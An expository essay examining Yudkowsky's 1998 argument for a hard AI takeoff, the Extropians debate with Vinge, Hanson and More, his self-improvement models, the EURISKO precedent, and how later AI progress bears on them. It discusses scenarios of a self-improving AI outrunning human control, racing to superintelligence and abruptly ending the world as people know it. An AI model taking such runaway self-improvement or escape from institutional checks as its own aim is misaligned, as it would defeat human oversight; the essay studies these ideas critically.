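# Yudkowsky's 1998 argument for a hard takeoff

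## The 1998 discussion and Yudkowsky's comment

In 1998 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American teenager who later founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an AI able to improve its own design would go very quickly from below human ability to far above it. He thought humanity could not avoid this and should welcome it. He made the argument in a short comment on the work of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, had asked for comments on Vinge's idea of a technological "singularity", and Yudkowsky's was one of thirteen he received. People now call the jump Yudkowsky described a hard takeoff, and AI risk researchers still argue about how likely one is.

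### Vinge's singularity and Good's explosion

Vinge predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, that within thirty years people would have the means to create an intelligence greater than their own, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He admitted that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he was more specific, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

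Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large computer network and its users might do so together. People might work so closely with their computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human mind directly. The first three depend mostly on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates largely on how steadily hardware had improved. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had put computers ten to forty years behind the raw power of the brain, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed. If the minority was right, computers might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion, and Vinge accepted that the singularity might then never come.

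But he was sure that if it could happen, it would. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that any country banning the work would only ensure that someone else finished first.

Vinge borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it means a point where a smooth, simple model fails. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite. In his 1998 replies to the commenters, he reduced the idea to two claims: that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that progress after that would be harder for humans to understand than any past advance. In this sense, the singularity is the creation of superhuman intelligence, and progress becomes harder to understand as a result.

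Neither claim is about speed, which Vinge argued for separately by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran the same kind of simulation at much higher speed would create a similar gap between themselves and humans. When commenters pressed him on timing in 1998, Vinge repeated the analogy, and Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, complained that he seemed only to be rephrasing a paragraph from the original paper.

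Vinge quoted a more explicit mechanism, which the statistician I. J. Good had described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. He had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) of an "explosion" that would begin once a machine was good enough to design a better one.

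Good's loop is an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which a system's gains in ability help it make further gains. The first machine in his loop already beats every human at everything, so the world would have human-level AI before the explosion began. Yudkowsky's version can start much earlier, with what he calls a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own design. A seed AI has to be good at rewriting itself, but it may start well below human ability at nearly everything else.

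Either loop ends in superintelligence, an intelligence far above the human level. In a hard takeoff, AI gets there from roughly human level in hours, days or months, while in a soft takeoff this takes years or decades. *AI takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, a site Yudkowsky later founded, distinguishes the two in about the same way. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge defined a hard takeoff more narrowly, as one that lasts perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious precursors. Vinge already used both terms in 1998, when Yudkowsky preferred to speak of a "Strong Singularity".

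### Thirteen comments and two weeks of debate

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson wrote that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it critically. To focus the discussion on one author, he invited 34 people to write about Vinge's concept. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) reported on 17 August that 13 of them had done so, each within a 1,500-word limit. The contributors included the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, and Hanson himself.

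Vinge replied to all thirteen in writing. Then, for two weeks from 6 September, anyone could join Vinge and the commenters in an open debate on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped that technology would let people outgrow their biological limits. Vinge took a modest part. In *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, Hanson (1998) had passed on Vinge's warning to the list that his university work might make him slow and brief.

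Extropy Online, the Extropians' web magazine, afterwards published the comments with Vinge's replies and a selection of the list posts. Many later readers will have read a shorter version, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader*. It has eight authors and leaves out Yudkowsky. It also leaves out Benford, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter and Damien Sullivan, so the editors did not single him out.

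Yudkowsky was 18 when his comment went online and turned 19 during the debate. His age surprised people on the list. One member, who had pictured a balding professor in his late fifties, asked which college he attended. In *Re: Eliezer is only nineteen years-old!!*, Yudkowsky (1999) answered that the question contained a false assumption. A week later, when others in the thread joked about the lack of proof, he gave his date of birth as 11 September 1979. That date fits an older thread, *Re: Eliezer at 18*, in which the Australian writer Damien Broderick wished him a happy birthday in September 1997.

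By then he had written a long design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he relied on throughout the debate. Since 1,500 words left no room for the technical case, he also wrote a companion essay. Yudkowsky (1998) announced it to the list in *SITE: Singularity Analysis* on 7 September, the second day of the debate.

Hanson invited the roboticist Hans Moravec and Good to take part, but neither wrote any of the thirteen comments. Other people cited Moravec, though for different views. On 17 September, Hanson remarked that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend explosive growth. Yudkowsky (1998) objected in *Re: Human AI to superhuman* that he was not alone, and named Moravec and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler as fellow "Strong Singularitarians". Yet Vinge had just credited Moravec with a soft-takeoff scenario, in which old-style humans keep the Earth and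 ruthless competition rules everywhere else. Vinge pointed readers to Moravec's forthcoming book, *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, and in 2005 he still listed it under soft takeoffs.

Vinge's placement is safer to follow because he tied it to a particular book, while Yudkowsky quoted nothing. The two men may also have meant different things. Someone can share Yudkowsky's confidence that machines will far surpass people and still expect it to take decades.

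### What Yudkowsky wrote

Yudkowsky opens his comment by warning that his first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity. He then gives three "facts", with the caveat that English has no proper word for an informed guess.

His first fact is that the singularity happens to every civilisation and will happen to ours. He wrote that every primitive species passes through savagery, civilisation and science into singularity, whether or not its members believe in it. Only earlier extinction can prevent this, for example through nuclear war or runaway nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules). In his view, about one species in a thousand has a long wait before the singularity, but humanity is not one of them, and deliberately trying to become one would only make extinction more likely.

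Nobody has ever observed another civilisation, so the figure of one in a thousand has no evidence behind it. Without the aliens, the claim is close to Vinge's, that a species that can build smarter minds will do so unless it destroys itself. Yudkowsky gave less support for it than Vinge, who at least named competition as a force that would push people on. Yudkowsky was more careful when challenged. In his post of 17 September he listed several outcomes that he had no argument against, such as humanity obliterating itself, or a superintelligence committing suicide or leaving the universe. He concluded that if none of these occurred, a Strong Singularity was "the most likely result", which is a much weaker claim than saying it happens to everyone.

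Yudkowsky's claim of a hard takeoff is in the second fact, that singularities are "rapid and complete". He immediately qualified it by saying that only the second of his two stages is rapid. The first stage, which he called Horizon, begins with the first transhuman, a being smarter than any human in at least one area. Progress speeds up, societies come under strain, and the threat of war with nanotechnology makes nuclear annihilation look sane by comparison. Horizon can last a generation. Towards its end, the transhumans start creating their successors, usually taking less than a year to write a seed AI.

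The seed AI starts the second stage, Transcend. It rebuilds itself into something smarter, which rebuilds itself again, and so on without stopping. All of this can take a fraction of a second, starting from a seed that is "far less than human". Both stages run on positive feedback. In Horizon the loop runs through the outside world, where smarter people make better technology and the technology makes people smarter, while in Transcend it runs inside a single program. Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting the second loop to run away are in the companion essay, which models how an AI's intelligence and the efficiency of its code improve each other.

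The two stages complicate any test of the forecast, because a generation of visible upheaval followed by a sudden jump would fit the comment but look just like a soft takeoff for most of that time. Yudkowsky also allowed for a shortcut, in which ordinary programmers would write a seed AI before any transhuman appeared. This "quick-kill" singularity would spare humanity the dangers of Horizon, but there would be much less warning.

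Third, Yudkowsky argued that little of present life would survive. The world people know depends on evolution, everyday-scale physics and the way mortal beings compete, and he expected superintelligence to override all three. He therefore criticized people who ask how the singularity will change the world for imagining the present world with one thing altered. He gave the example of a basketball in flight, in which an enormous number of particles, each of which could be doing quantum computation, together perform one simple integral. A superintelligence would simulate the ball with a tiny part of that matter and put the rest to better use. He answered the question of what life will be like afterwards with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

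The rest of the comment answers common questions, such as whether programmers could really write an AI equal to a human. Yudkowsky says they could, because they can cheat. They need only write the seed, and "an acorn is not a tree". They can also copy tricks from DNA or from developing brains. If silicon turned out to lack something essential, they could build the machine out of human neurons, and if ordinary humans failed at the job, enhanced ones could take over. These are decent replies to the charge that AI is impossible, but they do not bear on speed, since every one of these methods could succeed slowly.

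Yudkowsky offered a target date for the singularity but declined to predict when it would happen. He said the singularity is a good thing because smarter minds would be better at working out what is good. He closed with a technical note on why programmers should not give an AI fixed goals.

### Vinge's reply and his own odds

Vinge wrote that he felt "great emotional resonance" with the comment, and that this was a reason for him to be careful. Yudkowsky had argued eloquently that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, and Vinge wanted to agree. But he noticed that many of the most successful ideologies had paired those two claims, and that the pairing persuades people whether or not the claims are true. He added that they are sometimes true, and recommended watching events and comparing them with the scenarios. He did not dispute any particular step in Yudkowsky's reasoning.

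Vinge told More that he too expected a very fast transition, but his view of what it would mean was much darker than Yudkowsky's. He hoped for a soft takeoff, which he wrote would be "ever so much safer". In his reply to Anders Sandberg, another commenter, he imagined two states with rival military programs, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win permanently. The race would come down to a few final hours in which both sides took very big risks, and Vinge thought this might be an extinction event.

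Partway through the open debate, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, ranked the scenarios by how likely they seemed to him as of 15 September, an exercise he called "really foolish". He put first a very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution", by which he seems to have meant one that grows out of great numbers of small, connected computing elements. This differs from Yudkowsky's scenario of a single program rewriting its own code. He ranked second the possibility that there is no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software systems. Two slower routes tied for third: intelligence amplification, in which tools raise human ability, and "Metaman", in which people and their machines gradually come to act as one large organism.

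Vinge attached no probabilities, so he may not have thought the outcome he ranked first was more than 50% likely. His ranking is still odd for someone who hoped for a soft takeoff, because he considered that less likely than no singularity at all.

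## How a self-improving AI was expected to take off

The companion essay, *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), described a seed AI by three quantities: power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the AI's raw computing capacity, and efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power. When Hanson pressed him on the list for definitions, Yudkowsky admitted that intelligence had no good definition. He suggested concentrating on the ability to write code, which can be measured with programming tasks. Efficiency was easier to define, because if two programs reach the same solution in the same time, the one that needs half the processing power or memory is more efficient.

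### Intelligence, efficiency and power

In Yudkowsky's model, computing power and efficiency together determine the AI's intelligence. A smarter AI is better at making its own code more efficient, which gets more intelligence out of the same machine. The AI then uses the added intelligence to look for further improvements.

Yudkowsky expected power to stay outside this loop for most of the process. It would be constant in the short term, or at least have a ceiling, even if the ceiling was the whole Internet. Over months, it would rise slowly through Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer performance. It would rise sharply only once the AI was clever enough to design better circuits or help develop nanotechnology.

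Whether the loop continues depends on the curve of efficiency plotted against intelligence. Where the curve flattens, more intelligence yields almost no more efficiency, and the AI has hit what Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. It might get through by searching ten times as widely while running at a tenth of the speed, but he thought this could fail if the obstacle lay deep in the program's design. Where the curve is steep enough, the AI is at the Transcend Point. From there, each gain in intelligence improves efficiency enough to produce another gain as large or larger, or at least large enough to sustain the process.

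Yudkowsky accepted that the process could die out, so long as it did so unimaginably far above human intelligence. He also thought the Transcend Point required a minimum amount of power, and that the wrong amount could cause a bottleneck almost anywhere, perhaps even above human level.

To illustrate the threshold with an invented example, suppose each gain in intelligence lets the AI write better code, which produces a further gain r times as large. A first gain of 1 leads to gains of r, r² and so on, which add up to a total of 1/(1−r) if r is below 1. The total gain is 2 at r = 0.5, 10 at r = 0.9 and 100 at r = 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The value of r depends on how much efficiency the AI gets from extra intelligence and how much intelligence it gets from extra efficiency. If either is close to zero, self-improvement stalls.

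Yudkowsky put no numbers on this in 1998. His much later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* names returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue, and r roughly represents those returns here.

### Why jumps and stalls?

On 8 September, Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI would advance in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks" rather than slowly. He argued that progress would be either very easy or very hard, depending on whether each gain in intelligence brought enough efficiency to sustain the reaction. He called the process "inherently unbalanced" and expected slow improvement to come only from human intervention or added power.

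The example supports him on one point, that small differences in r matter a great deal near r = 1. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the total gain by ten, and raising it to 1 removes the limit. A later version of the argument, which *Why AI may not foom* quotes and criticises, illustrates this with Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor. If each fission sets off 0.9994 others on average, the reaction dies away, while at 1.0006 it grows until someone stops it.

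But gains that keep growing may still grow slowly. At r = 1.01, each round of gains is 1% larger than the last, so the gains take about 70 rounds to double in size. That would be just over a minute if a round lasted a second, or about 70 years if it lasted a year. Yudkowsky's model doesn't specify how long a round takes, so it cannot distinguish a hard takeoff from a soft one. He partly conceded this when he wrote that the AI might be slow enough for people to watch the snap in slow motion. *Why AI may not foom* raises the same difficulty, noting that activity in Fermi's reactor doubled every two minutes because neutrons reproduce quickly, which is not evidence of how fast an AI would improve.

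There is also no reason for r to stay constant. It might rise slowly as programmers improve the AI. At r = 0.5 the AI doubles the value of every improvement they make, at 0.9 it multiplies it by ten, and at 0.99 by a hundred. The programmers would see their work produce larger and larger gains well before the AI could manage without them, and growth just past r = 1 would start slowly. Or the AI might make the easy improvements first, so that its gains shrink from 1 to 1/2, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Each gain is smaller than the one before, so r is always below 1. The total still grows without limit, but so slowly that it takes a thousand rounds to reach about 7.5.

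The self-improvement loop alone does not produce the jump Yudkowsky predicted. His argument also requires r to rise steeply over a narrow range of intelligence and each round of improvement to be short. He conceded a role for human help, expecting in the same post "a long period while we add more computers and fiddle continuously with the code". While people keep doing both, the model allows years of steady progress.

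Yudkowsky also offered an equation, y' = P(y), in which the AI's rate of progress, y', is some function P of the level of progress it has already reached, y. He contrasted this with human evolution, in which natural selection improved human brains without being improved by them. He therefore thought that the comparisons Hanson favoured, with the history of human growth, were unreliable.

Yudkowsky then said he would bet all his worldly possessions that the AI would not follow the equation. The equation was "just an analogy showing the flaws of other analogies", and his forecast came from thinking through how his seed AI would behave. Nobody had built that AI, and when he announced its design document three days earlier, he had called the document about half complete. In the list of projections that followed the bet, the sudden jump comes after a line marked "Begin guesses".

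Hanson then asked why a breakthrough was plausible, rather than one logical possibility among many. Yudkowsky (1998), in *AI big wins*, replied on 1 October that for any reasonable function f, the equation y' = f(y) gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp". He had declined to rely on this kind of equation three weeks before, and the claim is wrong. His next paragraph contains a counterexample, in which he wrote ordinary technological progress as t' = t. This gives exponential growth, which can mean doubling every hour or every century, depending on the unit of time. If the equation is t' = e^t, which he thought more realistic once technology raises intelligence, growth does reach infinity in a finite time. If it is y' = 1/y, growth never stops but keeps slowing down. All three equations have the form he described, so the shape of the curve depends on which function is right.

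The most careful statement of the model came from the same exchange, when Hanson rewrote it as three rates of improvement, for power, efficiency and intelligence, each depending on the current level of all three. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that the AI hits a bottleneck when all three rates are zero. He assumed that it could not improve its own chips at first, so it would improve its intelligence until it got stuck, then its efficiency, and keep alternating. He guessed that an AI starting with 10^13 operations per second, human-level efficiency and the ability to design program architectures would stop only after it could invent nanotechnology. But he never specified the functions that determine the rates, so nobody could calculate or check this result.

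A week earlier Yudkowsky had also conceded that, with power held constant, the gains presumably add up to a finite amount. He called a small total a bottleneck and a large one a breakthrough. The question was then whether the AI would get far enough to build nanotechnology or to clearly beat humans in every domain. This is easier to defend than endless growth, but it also makes the process look less unbalanced, because the total could be moderate.

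### Architecture and the precedent of EURISKO

Yudkowsky expected a steep rise once an AI understood its own architecture, meaning how its parts fit together and what each part is for. He argued that an AI without this understanding can only make its existing parts work better, while an AI that has it can give itself new abilities or write a better AI. He therefore put the main bottleneck just before this stage and the Transcend Point at it. He said it was "just a guess" that no further bottleneck would follow.

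Yudkowsky's precedent was EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat of Stanford began planning in 1976. It was meant to discover new concepts and new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide the search for concepts. *EURISKO* (1983) explains that the program stored heuristics in the same format as the rest of its knowledge, so it could apply them to each other. In one run it loosened a successful heuristic by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new version was useless, so EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. At least one of these rules became permanent.

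EURISKO was most successful at Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and, under changed rules, in 1982. Most of its opponents in 1981 had about 20 ships with one huge gun each, while EURISKO had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. According to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), Lenat said he stopped entering because the organisers had threatened to discontinue the tournament if he won a third time.

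EURISKO won with human help. Lenat and his colleagues had to add 146 concepts about the game by hand. Lenat let the program run overnight, and each morning he threw out heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is improvement through human intervention, so the tournaments don't test what a seed AI would do on its own.

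Lenat's account supports Yudkowsky's diagnosis in one respect. Lenat had stored the program's control code in a form it could edit, hoping that it would make meaningful changes. He reported that this "has always resulted in bugs", partly because EURISKO did not know enough about programming. It sometimes made small improvements, such as replacing one test for equality with a faster one, but most such substitutions broke something, and it could not redesign the program as a whole. Looking back in 1999, Yudkowsky said that a limited set of heuristics can achieve only a limited set of improvements, after which the heuristics may work faster but not in qualitatively new ways.

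Yudkowsky still took the program seriously, writing in his comment for Hanson that he would have given a 5% chance of a singularity when Lenat ran it.

EURISKO is decent evidence that a self-improving program can stall because it does not understand its own design, but it cannot show what would happen to a program that did. Its history also offers some evidence against a sudden jump. Early on, EURISKO's new heuristics were nearly always worthless. They improved after Lenat broke the old heuristics into much smaller pieces, cutting the typical chunk of code from 60 lines to 3. This change of architecture brought better results "gradually, over the past six years". Yudkowsky could reply that progress was slow because a human was making the changes. Hanson instead concluded from Lenat's work that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge.

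### Starting below human level

Yudkowsky thought a seed AI could begin below human level. He expected the jump to start there and to pass human level quickly because of what he called the AI Advantage, the combination of human-style thought with a computer's speed and accuracy. As an example, he imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. The merged player could wonder where to put a queen and, a fraction of a second later, have checked a million moves.

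Programming would benefit most. Yudkowsky compared human programming to learning geometry without a visual cortex, because people can picture shapes without effort but have no comparable brain area for code. An AI could have a "codic cortex" and perceive code directly. If it also had every human ability, it would already be well above human level, so he saw no reason for it to stop there.

The size of the jump depends on how much computing power the first seed AI needs. Yudkowsky considered the case where human programmers are so clumsy that even a crude, barely conscious seed AI needs a hundred times the computing power of the brain. Twenty years on, it might use a tenth of the Internet and still run at "glacial speeds". But if it then got past the Transcend Point and became as efficient as the brain, it could do all its old thinking with 1% of its hardware and use the other 99% to get smarter.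 Worse original programming therefore leaves more room for a jump, provided the AI can find and remove the waste.

Yudkowsky also considered the opposite case, in which programmers do better than evolution and get human-level ability from a tenth of the brain's computing power. This AI would have no spare capacity to free up, and might be no better at programming than the people who wrote it. He thought it could stay at human level for years, through two or three doublings of computer power, but for ten years at most. That would be a soft takeoff, even if it ended suddenly. He still forecast a bottleneck followed by a sharp snap upwards, and he moved this forecast to the top of the extracts he posted to the list in *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998).

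### Max More's objection

More was sure that people would build human-level AI, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow at once. He wrote that a human-level mind could easily be run faster, but it would still have a limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning. Many people already study intelligence, and they have not made themselves any smarter. One AI might think much faster than one researcher, but a community of researchers can keep pace by dividing up the work. More expected that, without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, large improvements would take years, decades or even centuries.

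Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised and said it prompted him to write *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He then strengthened it by arguing that all humans operate at roughly the same level of intelligence, which might be a coincidence or might mark a bottleneck that every mind runs into. He wrote that anyone guessing where AIs will get stuck "could do worse" than to guess the human level.

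Yudkowsky answered that people do not wire their own brains. Genes direct that process, which has nothing like human intelligence. Since human intelligence played no part in it, the level humans reached does not show that a self-improving mind would stall there. He also said that brains probably stopped growing because extra neurons would have used too much energy, not because they would have been useless. This is a good reply to the argument from human uniformity, though Yudkowsky added that argument himself.

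Yudkowsky's reply to what More had actually written was weaker. More asked why an AI should succeed where a whole community of human-level researchers had not, and Yudkowsky's answer was the AI Advantage. That works if the first human-level AI has every human ability plus those of a machine. But Yudkowsky allowed that it might have only some human abilities and reach human level because the AI Advantage makes up for the rest. In that case the advantage is already counted in the AI's human-level performance, so it doesn't explain why the AI would succeed where the researchers had not. Yudkowsky also claimed that giving more neurons to one part of the brain easily makes a person smarter, but his evidence was something he had personally witnessed and could not formally prove.

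Twice in the essay, after a series of arguments against More, Yudkowsky acknowledged that More could be right. He also said he did not know whether he could reach superintelligence himself if he were suddenly able to reprogram his own neurons.

### Doubling times that shrink

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for a runaway comes from his earlier essay *Staring Into the Singularity* and does not use this model. Suppose that computer speed doubles every two years while humans do the research, and that computers as capable as humans then take over. After two years their speed doubles, so they can do the next two years' worth of thinking in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. The version Hanson quoted on the list had computers reaching human level around 2035, while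 another, which Papworth (2005) copied onto a blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, gave 2021.

Hanson called this the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, but asked whose thinking the doubling time was supposed to depend on. If it was all of humanity's, the population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in doubling times. If it was only hardware researchers' thinking, their numbers had also grown over half a century without a proportionate effect. He also did not think that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

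Damien Sullivan objected that the feedback loop was already running, since engineers used existing chips to design and simulate the next ones and could not have designed modern chips in two years without them. Growth had been exponential with this feedback, and he saw no reason for it to become explosive.

In a reply the same day, Yudkowsky said that the passage was an introduction to positive feedback and had never been a technical argument. He agreed that the scenario was implausible as it stood, because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still thought it was useful as a minimum case, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought.

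It is a minimum only if each doubling takes the same amount of thinking as the last. If each one takes twice as much, the faster computers only just keep up, every doubling takes two years, and the result is ordinary Moore's law. Yudkowsky later doubted that computer speed matters so directly. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagined engineers at Intel having to work with computers from 1998, and thought it would be "way off base" to expect their progress to fall back to the 1998 rate.

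## Hanson's objections and AI progress since 1998

Since Yudkowsky never specified the functions in his model, Hanson asked what evidence could support them. He listed other processes in which ability had grown, including the biosphere, the world economy, animal learning, cities and AI research, and asked which of them Yudkowsky would accept as a guide. Yudkowsky answered "None, of course", preferring to rely on his own design. Hanson continued to argue from these analogies, and AI research has since produced some evidence on each of them.

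### Easy improvements come first

A smarter designer is better at making any given improvement, but Hanson argued that designers make the easy, valuable improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder. Schools teach the most useful ideas early, so extra schooling eventually adds less. Average IQ scores had risen substantially over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Engineers had better computers but had not sped up Moore's law, because their design tasks had also become harder.

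Yudkowsky replied that a breakthrough opens up a new supply of easy improvements, as he thought had happened with the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. He had also argued that people, unlike a seed AI, had not improved themselves. Hanson replied that human genes had barely changed in 50,000 years but culture had changed enormously, and that cultures are as self-improving as anyone could ask because they choose what to teach their young. Yudkowsky answered that big wins are easy to miss over a short enough period, which didn't address Hanson's point about culture.

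Recent AI progress shows both patterns. Under the usual scaling laws, each further cut in a language model's prediction error takes more computing power than the last, much as Hanson would expect. But *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models look like a breakthrough of the kind Yudkowsky described, but people developed them, so they are weak evidence about whether an AI could find a long series of such breakthroughs alone.

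### Large and small insights

Hanson argued that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, someone could write them down on one page, and anybody who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was clearly not the case. Yudkowsky responded by writing such a page, with one or two sentences on each of five ideas. He added that the central insight of general relativity also fits into two sentences but takes years to understand.

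Yudkowsky supported his view with new work by the biologist Allen Orr, which modelled how species adapt through a few large mutations and many more small ones. Hanson could have cited it too, because the dispute is about how much of the total improvement the few large steps contribute, and counting the steps doesn't settle that.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most directly over Cyc, the project Lenat took up after EURISKO. Its staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, one small piece at a time. Hanson thought Lenat had learned from EURISKO that researchers had already found most of the big wins. Yudkowsky replied, "Lenat's wrong". He said Cyc had failed at all its major goals, and that Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with a lot of smaller ones.

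Yudkowsky was right to doubt Cyc's method, since today's leading systems get their knowledge by training on text. One of the five ideas on his page was neural networks, which he summarised as catching a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives that idea most of the credit in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writing that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Yudkowsky gave neural networks only a small part in his own design, where they would supply intuitions or help to form symbols.

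Making the idea work took many smaller ones. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, describes the entries, which include changes to the network's architecture, the low-level code and the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network during training. One of these, an optimiser called Muon, was later used to train the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

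Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of better data and better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public body of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two. Better data made training 12 times as efficient in its use of computing power, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They worked at a small scale, so the split may differ for the largest models. The result still favours Hanson, who stressed accumulated knowledge, although this knowledge came from collecting and filtering text rather than from anything like Cyc.

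### One program or a whole economy

Hanson also argued that the whole world economy improves together, and he saw no reason why one isolated program should improve faster. Yudkowsky wrote that he neither knew nor cared about world economic growth. He expected an AI of perhaps five times human intelligence to move very quickly to nanotechnology, and from there to billions of times human intelligence.

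In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky still pictured a small project, in which a programming team would add a few deep insights to the published ones and write an AI able to reprogram itself. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe it. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, compared that debate with the following decade of AI progress and thought Hanson's side fitted better, because huge amounts of computing power and data had been central. Garfinkel suspected that Yudkowsky's picture reflected the AI of the time, which was closer to ordinary programming. Hanson had not foreseen today's methods either.

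Developers today improve AI by changing the code and the data, with more and more help from AI, and then training a successor, rather than waiting for a program to rewrite itself. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, gw (2026) cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs, and infers a gap of five or six months between two OpenAI models released in 2026. That gap gives a length for each round of improvement, which the 1998 model lacked. In the earlier example, where each gain is r times the last, the gains would take about 32 years to double at r = 1.01 and about nine months at r = 1.5, if each round lasted five and a half months. Yudkowsky could object that a capable enough AI would find a quicker way to improve itself than training a successor from scratch.

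Single companies do pull ahead for a while. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, compares the leading labs on Epoch's capability index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, which put it clearly in front, and Anthropic caught up after its own rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Progress is therefore more local than in Hanson's picture of a world improving together, but one lab's lead has so far lasted only until a rival sped up as well.

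### Growth rates and levels

Hanson accepted that human history contains sharp breaks, but argued that these were changes in the rate of growth, and that totals still took time to build up afterward. He wrote that however suddenly the Cro-Magnons appeared, their numbers did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. He therefore thought history gave reason to believe that growth might speed up again, but not to expect "AI gods in a few weeks".

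Yudkowsky answered that greater intelligence had sped up the growth of culture and population but had not fed back into intelligence. If that is right, history contains no jump in levels because it contains no example of the feedback loop he described. History would then not be evidence against him, but his reply gives no reason to think the loop would be fast.

So far AI has behaved more as Hanson described. On the index that nostalgebraist used, each lab's progress was roughly a straight line, then a steeper one. METR tracks the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, this length used to double every seven months, but for models from 2024 and 2025 it doubled about every three and a half. Growth thus rose from about 3.3 times a year to 10 times, though according to the post this change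 may be partly an artefact of the measurements.

AI can improve steadily on an index and still have a sudden effect on the world. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a slower takeoff, argued over this point (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky's example was AlphaGo, a Go program that added few new ideas to existing AI but broke the trend in playing strength. He thought an AI with 95% of the necessary technology might have far less than 95% of the effect.

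### Slow institutions

More doubted that human-level AI would quickly become superintelligent. He also doubted that a superintelligence would quickly change the world, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". In his view, a superintelligence would have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and people's cooperation, and would mostly have to work at the pace of existing organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before any clear gain in productivity appeared.

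Yudkowsky's solution to this in 1998 was nanotechnology. He accepted Drexler's claim that it would allow enormous computing power, and he believed that existing laboratory equipment could build the first self-copying machine once someone had solved the research problems. An AI with its own molecular factories would not have to wait for anyone else's. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he was plainly wrong about that.

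By 2021 Yudkowsky had come to agree with much of what More said about institutions. He told Christiano that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. But he drew the opposite conclusion to More's. He argued that if institutions hold back every AI too weak to get past them, world output will stay on trend until an AI is strong enough, and then the world as people know it will end abruptly. Christiano instead predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within one year.

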